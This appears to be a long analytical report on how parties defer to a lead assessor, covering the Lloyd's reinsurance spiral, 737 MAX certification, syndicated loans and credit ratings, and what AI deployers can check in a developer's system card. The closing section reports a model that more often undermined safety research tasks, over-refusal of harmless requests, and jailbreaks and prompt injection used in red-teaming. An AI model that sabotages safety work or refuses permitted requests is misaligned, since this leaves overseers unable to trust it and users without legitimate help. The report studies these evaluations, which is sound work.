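The warnings are also hard to reconcile with a simple cascade, which one piece of public information can break. The underwriter Richard Outhwaite described the dangers in a speech in April 1988, and a group of actuaries published a report that year explaining why the top layers were too cheap. Yet some underwriters were still cutting their prices after Hurricane Hugo in September 1989. They may not have believed the warnings, or they may have had reasons to cut prices anyway.

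Several such reasons existed:

- **Commissions.** Brokers took 10% each time a risk changed hands, and the agents who ran syndicates earned more by writing more business.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Pearson notes that large broking firms owned most of the managing agencies, and so controlled the syndicates to which they brought business.
- **Inexperienced entrants.** Marine underwriters who could no longer make money from ordinary shipping business moved into catastrophe reinsurance without the skills for it. Lloyd's investors, known as Names, had also multiplied from about 6,000 in 1970 to 34,000 in 1989, and agents needed somewhere to put their capital.
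- **Poor records.** The standard questionnaire for pricing this business asked mainly about premium income. Income can fall while exposure rises, which is what happened as competition drove prices down.

Better records might not have been enough. In *Cascading Losses in Reinsurance Networks*, Klages-Mundt and Minca (2019) used data on real American reinsurance contracts to simulate how losses spread between insurers. They found that even a firm with unrealistically precise knowledge of the whole network could remain highly uncertain about its own losses. In the example, B would have needed to know how much cover A and C had bought, as well as its own exposure.

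People still disagree about how much of this was dishonest. Pearson writes that unscrupulous underwriters could offload the worst risks onto "dustbin" syndicates of outsiders. *Governance lessons from Lloyd's crisis still relevant today*, published in 2025 by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes "dump syndicates" left with vast losses. Walker's committee found no conspiracy and only a small advantage for insiders, but its records were incomplete and it looked only at Lloyd's, although about as many companies as syndicates took part.

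Following other underwriters' prices probably helped low prices spread, but circular contracts and a bad pricing rule could have caused heavy losses without it. Separating these causes would require comparing syndicates that mostly followed with similar ones that set their own prices, and none of these accounts does that.

### What the courts expected of underwriters

About half of all Names were in litigation against Lloyd's agents and underwriters by 1993. In the leading case, 3,095 Names sued over the Gooda Walker syndicates, which specialised in spiral business. Mr Justice Phillips ruled in their favour, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1994). He found the underwriters at fault because their large exposure was "unintended, unplanned and unjustified by any proper analysis of risk", not because of its size alone. The Names' lawyers put the damages at £504 million, according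 to The Independent, but the agents and their insurers could not pay everything the courts awarded in such cases.

Many others had made the same mistake, but that did not help the underwriters. Phillips held that specialists should have understood the spiral, as some people in the market had. In a later case, the judge said a competent underwriter would keep track of total exposure, estimate the largest probable loss, and buy enough reinsurance to cover it.

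An underwriter who did all this would protect one syndicate, but not necessarily the market. When B buys more cover in the example, the loss moves to A. Bell argues, partly for this reason, that spiral business was unreasonable however carefully an underwriter conducted it. The Names in the main cases never made that argument, so the courts never had to decide it.

English courts have also considered how far a follower can rely on what the broker told the lead. In *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co Ltd and Another v Pine Top Insurance Co* (1994), the House of Lords held that an insurer can cancel a contract over an undisclosed fact only if the non-disclosure induced it to accept its terms. In the appeal summarised in *Rehearing/Review*, the reinsurer ARIG lost because it had not shown that it would have refused the contracts or taken a different share had it known the full facts.

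This rule is hard for a blind follower to satisfy, because the follower must show that facts it never asked about would have changed its decision. It can argue that the broker misled it indirectly by misleading the lead it trusted. Lord Mansfield accepted in the eighteenth century that a statement to the first underwriter extends to the others, but later judges doubted this. The point was still disputed in *Brotherton v Aseguradora Colseguros SA (No 3)* (2003, reported by i-law), which concerned reinsurers who had not heard of press reports alleging misconduct by the president of a Colombian bank.

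Followers can settle some of this in advance by contract. A 2004 judgment published by the National Archives concerns several syndicates that had agreed to be bound by any risk a lead accepted within set terms. The judge called most of them "true followers, relying on the skill and judgment" of the lead's underwriters. One syndicate had kept the right to examine each risk and decide for itself.

### One certificate for an aircraft

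The 737 MAX is closer to the AI case, because its manufacturer did much of the safety assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Other countries' authorities made some checks of their own but largely accepted the FAA's certificate, so they relied, through the FAA, on Boeing's assessment.

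The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. It had new engines and a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. DW reported that investigators suspected that MCAS did this on both fatal flights because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

After the second crash, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff in reviewing how it had certified the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in October 2019. Boeing had first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds, which made a relatively mild system much more aggressive. The team's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody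 had dealt with the consequences of that change.

The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it properly, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The documents Boeing sent did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", according to the review, as quoted in Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). A foreign authority that accepted the FAA's certificate therefore relied on a regulator that had not itself fully examined MCAS.

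Deference does not explain everything that went wrong. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the regulator normally reassesses only the changed parts and whatever they affect. The review team found that this process had been followed for the MAX's flight controls, but that it didn't require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. Other authorities used a similar, internationally coordinated rule, so an authority that assessed the MAX independently might also have approved it. An AI developer that tests only what has changed since its last model risks missing interactions in the same way.

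In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A more sceptical regulator might have asked better questions and still been misled.

### Who broke ranks

Other countries kept relying on the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond if the system malfunctioned, and the aircraft kept flying. An internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

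Unlike the first crash, the second, on 10 March 2019, led regulators to ground the MAX within days. China and Indonesia grounded their fleets the next day, while the FAA was still publicly calling the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed on 12 March, and Canada on the 13th. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day, citing new evidence of similarities between the two flights.

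None of these authorities had completed an investigation. But they knew that a new model had crashed twice in less than five months, both times shortly after take-off, and a temporary grounding would be far less harmful than a third crash. Some may have acted mainly because others had, as the theory of herding would predict. If so, copying helped to correct the earlier mistake.

The authorities also stopped treating the FAA's approval as sufficient. The FAA cleared a modified MAX in November 2020, but the European Union's regulator waited another ten weeks. It had carried out its own test flights and reviewed the entire flight control system, not only MCAS. Unlike the FAA, European and Canadian regulators let pilots disable a false stall warning that might distract them. China took until December 2021 to approve the changes.

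Deference explains more of the 737 MAX case than of the London spiral. It largely explains why the FAA missed the danger and why airlines in so many countries were flying the aircraft when the first one crashed, though not why Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the world's leading aviation regulator. Deployers of AI models often have no equivalent of the FAA.

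### The cases nobody investigates

Reports like these are written after something goes badly wrong, so they don't cover the reinsurance slips on which the followers trusted the lead and the price was right. Hart noted that airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and that US airlines had recorded one passenger death in more than ten years. The FAA was delegating certification work to manufacturers throughout that time. If nearly every safe aircraft also went through delegated certification, finding that an unsafe one did is weak evidence of how much risk delegation adds. Measuring that would take a comparison with similar aircraft that the regulator had assessed more fully itself.

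Investigators also know the outcome. Phillips could see in 1994 that Outhwaite's speech had been prophetic, but in 1988 it was one opinion among many. Even outside experts struggled to estimate the losses before they became clear. In 1990 the Dutch reinsurance group NRG bought Victory, a London reinsurer deeply involved in the spiral, for £140 million, after actuaries and accountants had examined its reserves. The reserves were about £24 million, but losses on the account containing Victory's spiral business came to £360 million. When NRG sued its advisers, the court largely cleared them because people understood the spiral so poorly at the time.

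The surviving evidence is slanted. Pearson warns that Lloyd's played down conflict in its internal records, that journalists wanted a good scandal, and that ruined Names were seeking redress. An underwriter defending a negligence claim also had good reason to blame an unforeseeable run of catastrophes rather than admit to copying the lead underwriter's price without checking it.

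## Mispricing in syndicated loans and credit ratings

No published study appears to measure how often insurers at Lloyd's accept a wrong price because they follow the lead insurer. Such a study would be hard to do because, as Gesmann and Moore point out, there is no public database. Even if followers recorded their own prices before they saw the lead's, researchers would still have to compare both prices with the eventual claims.

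Suppose a lead prices 1,000 similar risks at £100,000 each. A follower, without knowing the lead's price, prices half of them at £90,000 and the other half at £110,000. If claims and costs average £100,000 in both halves, the follower's estimates contained no useful information, and it lost nothing by ignoring them. If they average £95,000 and £105,000, the follower was right about which risks would cost more, but the difference was half what it estimated. The lead underpriced the more expensive risks by £5,000 each, and the follower could have avoided its share of that loss by relying on its own estimates.

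Syndicated loans and credit ratings also involve many parties relying on one assessment, and they have left much better records.

### What the lead bank keeps

When a company wants a larger loan than one bank is willing to make, a lead bank examines the borrower, negotiates the terms and finds other lenders to fund part of the loan. These lenders leave most of the checking and monitoring to the lead bank.

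Participants in a syndicated loan have more influence on the price than followers at Lloyd's. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants often bid without seeing one another's offers. For example, a bank might offer $25 million at an interest rate 2.75 percentage points above a benchmark, but only $15 million at 2.5 points. The lead adds up the offers before setting the rate, so participants who have doubts can push it up.

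According to Jin and colleagues, the economist Amir Sufi found in 2007 that lead lenders keep a larger share of a loan when outsiders have more trouble judging the borrower. A large share is a sign of confidence, as it is on an insurance slip.

*Asymmetric information effects on loan spreads* (Ivashina, 2009) estimates how much more borrowers pay because participants know less than the lead. When the lead keeps a larger share of a loan, participants are reassured and accept a lower interest rate, but the lead wants a higher rate because its risk is more concentrated. Simply comparing rates on loans with large and small lead shares would mix these two effects. Ivashina separated them using changes in the risk of the lead's other loans, which affect how much of a new loan the lead wants to keep but in principle have nothing to do with the new borrower. The information effect came to about 4%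 of the total cost of credit, or $400,000 on a loan that costs the borrower $10 million.

This suggests that participants know they depend on the lead and charge for it. It doesn't show that the price is wrong, because their estimates of the risk could still be right on average.

The lead bank's share of a loan does seem to indicate the loan's quality. *How do lead banks use their private information about loan quality* (Balasubramanyan, Berger and Koepke, 2019) compared lead banks' shares with their confidential internal ratings of the same loans. Lead banks kept more of the loans they privately rated well, and those loans had lower interest rates.

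However, a lead can sell its share soon afterwards. *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, 2020) tracked the ownership of 71,007 loans between 1993 and 2018 in a registry that American bank supervisors maintain. Leads sold their entire share in 3% of credit lines, 12% of term loans intended for banks, and 48% of term loans intended for institutional investors, such as investment funds. In these institutional loans, the average lead share fell from 47% at the start to 13% within ten days and 6% within a year. Many leads still had other loans to the same borrower, but in 17% of the institutional loans, the lead had practically no exposure to the borrower at some point.

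Surprisingly, the loans that lead banks sold did no worse than the ones they kept, and if anything slightly better. This was true even when Blickle and colleagues compared similarly risky loans that the same bank had arranged in the same quarter. They suggest that lead banks have other reasons to be careful. A lead bank commits to a loan before it has found all the buyers, so it can get stuck with a bad one, and it loses market share when its loans go wrong.

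Part of the result may come from which loans leads manage to sell. Leads were less likely to sell a loan when bad news about the borrower arrived while they were still looking for lenders, which would make the sold loans look better as a group. Other economists have found that borrowers do better when the lead has more at stake, so the question remains open. Two loans can also default equally often even if one pays its lenders too little for the risk.

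### When a lead's borrowers fail

A lead that sells its whole share still has a reputation to protect. In *Does Poor Performance Damage the Reputation of Financial Intermediaries?*, Gopalan, Nanda and Yerramilli (2011) used data on more than 28,000 loans over 15 years to examine how participants treat a lead after several of its borrowers, or one very large one, go bankrupt. They counted a lead as having "large bankruptcies" if its outstanding loans to borrowers that went bankrupt in a year exceeded 10% of the amount it had recently syndicated per year.

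After a year in which their borrowers had large bankruptcies, lead arrangers kept 4.95 percentage points more of the loans they arranged, which would raise the median lead share from 38.6% to about 43.5%. They also syndicated fewer loans and had more trouble attracting participants. Of the 88 leads whose borrowers had large bankruptcies, about 23 stopped syndicating within a year of the first bankruptcy.

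A bank that has just lost a lot of money might lend differently for other reasons, so Gopalan and colleagues controlled for the lead's capital and for whether its new borrowers were in the same industries and places as the bankrupt ones. The effect remained, and it was stronger when the bankruptcies came soon after the loan or the loans had low interest rates, which is when the lead most plausibly misjudged the risk. Participants therefore seem to distinguish, at least roughly, between bad assessments and bad luck.

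But reputation had no such effect on the largest leads. The top 5% of leads by volume, which arranged close to half of all the loans, didn't have to keep a larger share of their loans after large bankruptcies. Neither did leads with more than a quarter of the lending in the borrower's industry or state. This is probably because participants can't easily do without them. A few dominant banks led over half of US lending by volume, according to *Lender Reputation and the Information Content of Bank Loans* (2010). After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, some participants in a loan to it accused the lead, J.P. Morgan Chase, of hiding the company's condition. Many banks were reluctant to sue because J.P. Morgan could shut them out of future loans, according to press reports that Gopalan and colleagues cite.

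The penalty was also smaller in recessions and in years when many leads had large bankruptcies. Participants may be right to blame the economy in such years, but the smaller penalty gives leads the same reason to copy their rivals that Scharfstein and Stein's managers had.

Both limits are a problem for AI deployers who rely on reputation to keep developers careful. Only a few developers make the leading models, so a deployer may have no better alternative after a failure. And if several developers miss the same flaw, none of them will look unusually careless.

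### Several banks' estimates for the same loan

American supervisors also collect figures similar to those missing at Lloyd's. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve asked nine large banks for their own risk estimates on loans they held. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compares these estimates for 659 loans that at least two of the banks shared.

The median estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year was 0.36%. When two banks estimated this chance for the same loan, their estimates differed by a median of 0.17 percentage points, and by more than one point in over 10% of cases. On a $100 million loan, a bank that expects a 0.36% chance of default and a 40.7% loss if the borrower defaults (the median estimates) expects to lose about $147,000 a year. A bank that puts the chance of default 0.17 points higher expects to lose about $216,000,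 or 47% more.

Only a few of the banks were consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than the others about defaults, so most of this disagreement concerned particular loans. The banks differed more consistently about how much they would lose in a default, and those that expected heavier losses tended to take smaller shares, as a London follower with doubts should. But these were nine of the country's largest banks, and a small lender with a few staff may have had no estimate of its own.

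Jin and colleagues had later, more detailed data of the same kind. For the median loan, the banks' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of default differed by 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median estimate. Some of the disagreement came from the banks' credit models. In the transportation industry, for instance, some banks gave a borrower's profitability about four times as much weight as others did. For each standard deviation of additional disagreement, a loan's interest margin over the benchmark was about 4% higher. The more pessimistic banks were more likely to leave the syndicate within a year.

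Loan participants, at least large banks, therefore often don't follow the lead blindly. But these figures don't show how much they deferred to the lead when they joined. The banks reported their estimates after seeing the lead's terms, and some may have adjusted their views to match. Banks that refused to join aren't included, so the data probably understate the original disagreement.

Some risk estimates may also reflect a bank's own needs more than its judgement. Regulators let large banks use these estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold, and lower estimates reduce that amount. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the estimates of banks in the same syndicate and found that banks short of capital tended to report lower risks.

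The figures also don't show whether the prices were wrong. Jin and colleagues found that loans with more disagreement didn't default more often, but the pessimistic banks may still have been better than the lead at picking out the bad loans. To find out, researchers would need to compare each bank's estimate with the lead's and then with what happened to the borrower, as in the £90,000 and £110,000 example.

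### Ratings on subprime mortgages

Researchers have run this kind of test on credit ratings. A credit rating is a grade, such as AAA (the highest), that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to default. The company that issues the security usually chooses and pays the agency. Unlike a lead insurer or a lead bank, the agency doesn't take a share of the risk.

The ratings were on American mortgage-backed securities. To create these, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments, ranked by priority. If $850 million of a $1 billion deal is rated AAA, the owners of the other claims bear the first $150 million of losses before the AAA owners lose any money. The industry calls this 15% cushion subordination. A stricter agency requires a bigger cushion for the same loans.

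In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) studied 3,144 mortgage-backed securities deals from 2001 to 2007. These were nearly 90% of all deals from that period backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) or the somewhat safer "Alt-A" mortgages. The deals contained 12.1 million loans, or about 3,800 each, so a buyer would have good reason to leave the assessment to someone else.

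The ratings were informative, since deals with riskier mortgages generally had bigger cushions against losses. But from the start of 2005 to mid-2007, the mortgages in new deals became much riskier while the share of highly rated securities stayed about the same. Adjusted for the extra risk, the agencies' standards had fallen.

The agencies blamed a collapse in house prices that almost nobody had expected. Moody's, one of the largest, also said it had raised its loss expectations for subprime loans by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. An unforeseeable shock could make a reasonable rating look wrong, so comparing deals from the same year is a better test. If a rating takes account of everything known at the time, no other information available then should predict which deals will do worse than their ratings imply.

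Ashcraft and colleagues found that mortgage deals full of loans with obvious warning signs, such as low credit scores and large debts relative to the house's value, did worse than their ratings implied. So did deals with many "low-doc" loans, for which borrowers had provided little proof of their income. The pattern also appeared in earlier years that the crisis hardly touched, and in data available before it began, which suggests it was not just a result of risky loans suffering more in the crash. A buyer with a simple statistical model could have noticed the problem.

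Some of these errors spread further. Banks bought the riskier mortgage securities, pooled them again and sold new securities called collateralised debt obligations. The size of the cushion in these deals depended directly on the ratings of the securities inside them. Someone who saw a good rating at both stages might have thought two separate assessments agreed, although the second took the first as given.

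### Did the ratings make prices wrong?

A bad rating produces a bad price only if buyers rely on it. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) tested whether they did in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*. Among subprime securities that looked alike in all the other recorded data, buyers paid more for those with higher ratings. If the agency knew something extra, those securities should also have defaulted less often, by enough to justify their higher prices. But the part of the rating that the other data didn't explain predicted defaults much less well than it predicted prices. Buyers therefore seem to have given ratings more weight than they deserved.

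Of the evidence here, this comes closest to measuring mispricing through deference, though its authors called it preliminary. It also doesn't show that buyers believed the ratings, because a bank may need less capital to hold AAA securities than lower-rated ones, and so may pay more for the grade even if it thinks the agency is wrong. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2012) found signs of this in securities backed by commercial mortgages. After regulators loosened the capital rules, the extra yield that highly rated securities paid over corporate bonds fell significantly.

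Some buyers were sceptical of the ratings. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) asked whether agencies rated large issuers more generously because they brought in more business. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, large issuers paid higher yields than small ones on securities with similar ratings, so buyers apparently discounted the large issuers' ratings. The prices of large issuers' securities also fell further later. The extra yield may have been too small, or it may have been fair compensation for a risk that happened to turn out badly.

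The error also looks much larger when measured by 2008 market prices than by final repayments. Many of these securities traded far below their face value during the crisis, and agencies cut the ratings of those issued from 2005 on by between three and ten grades on average. But *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that AAA subprime securities did better than other parts of the market. On average, the AAA mortgage securities of those years had accumulated losses of only 2.3% by 2013.

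There is good evidence that prices followed ratings and that some ratings were less accurate than public information allowed. It is much less certain how much of the mispricing came from trust in the agencies and how much came from rules that rewarded a high grade regardless.

### Publishing only the kindest rating

An issuer can also get a flattering rating without any agency lowering its standards, by asking several agencies for their opinions and hiring only the most favourable. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) explains that this practice, known as rating shopping, can bias published ratings upwards and weaken the agencies' incentive to be accurate.

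The bias resembles the one in the lowest of several insurance quotes. Suppose a $1 billion deal really needs a cushion of 20%. Each agency's estimate is right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

| Agencies that assess the deal | Average cushion if the issuer publishes only the kindest rating | Amount that gets an AAA rating | Standard deviation of the average of all the ratings |
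|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | $800 million | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 18.9% | $811 million | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 18.3% | $817 million | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 17.7% | $823 million | 0.9 points |

With five agencies, an extra $23 million of securities wrongly gets an AAA rating. If the issuer had to publish all five ratings, buyers could average them, as with the insurance quotes. Adding assessors therefore helps when buyers see every result but does harm when the seller chooses which one to show.

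The harm grows if the agencies respond by relaxing their standards. An agency that keeps its standards will lose business to one that relaxes them, so a new competitor may push all of them to be lenient. Jerry Fons, a former Moody's executive, told Congress that the large banks had found it easy to play the agencies off against one another. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that standards slipped when the volume of new deals peaked and the agencies had the most business to win, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

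If investors paid for ratings, issuers would have no say in who assesses them, but investors would have the same reason to free-ride as the ten deployers who share one test. Investors also don't always want an accurate rating. A bank that can hold less capital against AAA securities may like a generous rating as much as the issuer does.

As another remedy, some economists have proposed that issuers keep paying for ratings but that a central body decide who rates each deal, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. In May 2010 the US Senate passed a bill to create such a body for complex securities. But in November 2014 Morningstar Credit Ratings said that issuers still tightly controlled the choice of agency, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* (2014). Morningstar added that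 the agencies had not lowered their standards so far. As a rating agency itself, Morningstar had a commercial interest in complaining about how issuers chose.

In the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, American lawmakers also told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations, which had given ratings official weight. This can reduce demand for high ratings that nobody believes. But it doesn't give a pension fund the staff to examine 3,800 mortgages, so the fund may keep relying on the rating because it has nothing better.

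AI deployers could face both problems. A developer that hires three outside testers and publishes only the most favourable report is shopping in the same way, and a deployer can't correct for this without knowing how many reports there were. And if a company's purchasing rules allow any model with a published safety evaluation, its staff may choose a model without asking whether the evaluation is any good.

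## What deployers can see of a developer's evaluation, and what they check

A deployer judging a developer's evaluation usually has to start with the system card. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is more than 300 pages long, is a good example because outside researchers have analysed it. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as are the successors Anthropic has since released. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

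### What a deployer can repeat

A deployer with access to Fable 5 can check some of the developer's results. It can run the model on public question sets and count how often the model refuses harmless requests, though it would have to write those requests itself.

Deployers can't check most of the evidence on dangerous abilities themselves. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, without safeguards, wrote a complete working exploit for the Firefox browser in 221 of 250 attempts. A deployer that asked Fable 5 to do the same would mostly be testing its safeguards. Anthropic measured those safeguards with an automated attacker that ordinary customers don't have. It built the attacker from an older model's helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 to complete 57%.

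Some tests need people as well as models. In one Anthropic trial, seven chemists with access to the model and three with only the internet worked separately on a scenario involving a novel chemical agent, and outside experts graded the results. A bank can't repeat this trial. Even Anthropic's result is imprecise, because the comparison group had only three people.

| Evidence in the card | What a deployer would need to repeat it |
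|---|---|
| Scores on public question sets | The released model, and sometimes a large computing budget |
| Responses to harmful and harmless requests | The released model, and Anthropic's requests or similar ones |
| Ability to write exploits | Mythos 5 without safeguards |
| Resistance to automated attacks | An attacker built on a model that doesn't refuse |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | A version without safeguards, and specialists to use it and grade the results |

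Some of the evidence also comes from models other than the one on sale. Several biology tests used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Anthropic expected its dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but didn't compare the two directly. Several of the outside firms that attacked the cybersecurity safeguards worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not on Fable 5.

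A deployer such as a bank, if it attacked the safeguards itself, would probably try publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. It could easily get a reassuring result and learn little about what a skilled attacker could do. When one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks, Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful requests about hacking. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed its own jailbreak within a few hours. It worked on single questions, and after about two more days the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. The institute warned that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

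Small tests also miss rare failures. Suppose a bank asks its chatbot 300 questions and gets no bad answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the bank can't confidently rule out failure rates much below 1%. At a million conversations a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 bad answers. The bank would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

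### The developer's app and the deployer's product

A result may not apply to a deployer's product even if the deployer could repeat the test. For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5's responses to harmful requests in two settings. One was its own app, claude.ai, where the model receives a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's messages). The other was the interface other companies use to connect to the model, where it was tested without a system prompt.

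| Out of 10,000 requests of each kind | Connection for other companies, no system prompt | Anthropic's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful response | 306 | 149 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 1 | 49 |

Anthropic's app therefore produced about half as many harmful responses, but refused more harmless requests. A mortgage chatbot that runs on a bank's own system prompt matches neither column. The bank's instructions might make the model more careful than it is in Anthropic's app, or they might tell it to be as helpful as possible and undo some of that caution.

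The difference matters most where Anthropic fixed a problem only in its own app. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic wrote that updates to the app's system prompt had "largely dealt with" this and some child-safety problems, and that it was working on them in training for future models. A company that builds a wellbeing service on either model doesn't get those instructions automatically. If its staff read only the summary, they could easily assume the fix applied to their service.

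There are smaller gaps too. The test of harmful requests covered seven languages, but not German or Spanish. Anthropic's app automatically switches blocked requests to a weaker model, but companies that connect through the main programming interface get a refusal by default and have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic describes the Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June, because it updates system prompts and safeguards on a different schedule from models. It also revised the card twice within about two weeks, once to describe a changed safeguard and once to correct the summary's assessment of alignment risk (roughly, harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions) from "low" to "very low".

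### Is this card unusually bad?

Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Similar practices are common among leading developers. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its model compares with competitors, and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

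Simula's sharpest criticism is that the card reports declines in safety under a reassuring headline. In the UK institute's tests, by Simula's account, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula also concluded that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that hijack the model. Anthropic's more favourable summary reports a record low rate of successful attacks on one outside benchmark, and scores between those of two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests. Both accounts could be accurate, because the result depends on which test is used and which older model is the comparison. A deployer would have to read the detailed results to see which test most resembled its own product.

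Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A deployer testing its product could have mistaken the drop in performance for a weakness of the model. Anthropic replaced the safeguard two days after the launch with one that passes such requests to an older model, as the card's list of changes shows.

Reporting used to be less complete. In July 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that most developers published tests of a model's dangerous abilities before safeguards or tests of the safeguards, but seldom both. The paper's own small study shows why both are needed. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70% to 75% right. When the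 researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a weapon, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A deployer that saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky. Anthropic's 2026 card includes both kinds of test.

For everyday harms, outsiders may be a better source than the developer. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, most of them entirely by third parties. They looked for evidence on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only developers can give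 authoritative information on matters such as the source of the training data. The study's figures leave out tests by bodies such as the UK institute, which mostly concern other dangers, so they don't show how well developers report on weapons or hacking. The study also isn't fully independent of Simula's analysis, because Michael Riegler, who led that analysis, is also an author of this study.

Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that such disclosures are often a low priority unless they affect sales or legal compliance. Deployers could therefore probably get more information if enough of them made it a condition of buying. But each deployer would benefit from the others' demands without making its own, as with the shared test that nobody wants to pay for.

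### What deployers report doing

Reuel and colleagues say it's common to rely on a developer's reported results when choosing a model, partly because this requires no computing. They state this as background and didn't survey deployers to establish it.

The best recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems the firms reported, but 53% of those the firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

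Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. The figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. If both figures describe the same firms, at least 57% of firms rely mainly on assurances without understanding the systems in depth, and at least 5% rely mainly on assurances even though they have that understanding.

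Relying on assurances can mean different things. One firm may have read the supplier's evidence, compared it with the planned use and decided that more testing wasn't worth the cost. Another may trust the supplier because it is well known. In a third, nobody may have asked whether the system was tested for the firm's purpose, because the purchasing staff thought it was a technical matter and the technical staff thought the supplier had dealt with it. All three could give the same answer in a survey. The Chinese word used to describe the assurances, 安全, can mean safety or security, and a firm that takes a supplier's word on data security may still test whether its chatbot gives sound advice.

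Other answers suggest that policies are more common than checks. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic reviews. These firms were answering their own regulators, so they had some reason to appear careful. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 24% and 81% figures would be about eight percentage points. A retailer with no financial supervisor may well check less than a bank.

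In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms already reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, and a third claimed a complete one, according to Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security*. Respondents attributed the gap partly to third-party models. The survey question covered all of a firm's AI, so the later figure of 24% for outside systems doesn't prove that understanding has declined. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a UK Parliament committee in October 2025 that one of the main concerns was whether managers understand the models, perhaps particularly those from third parties.

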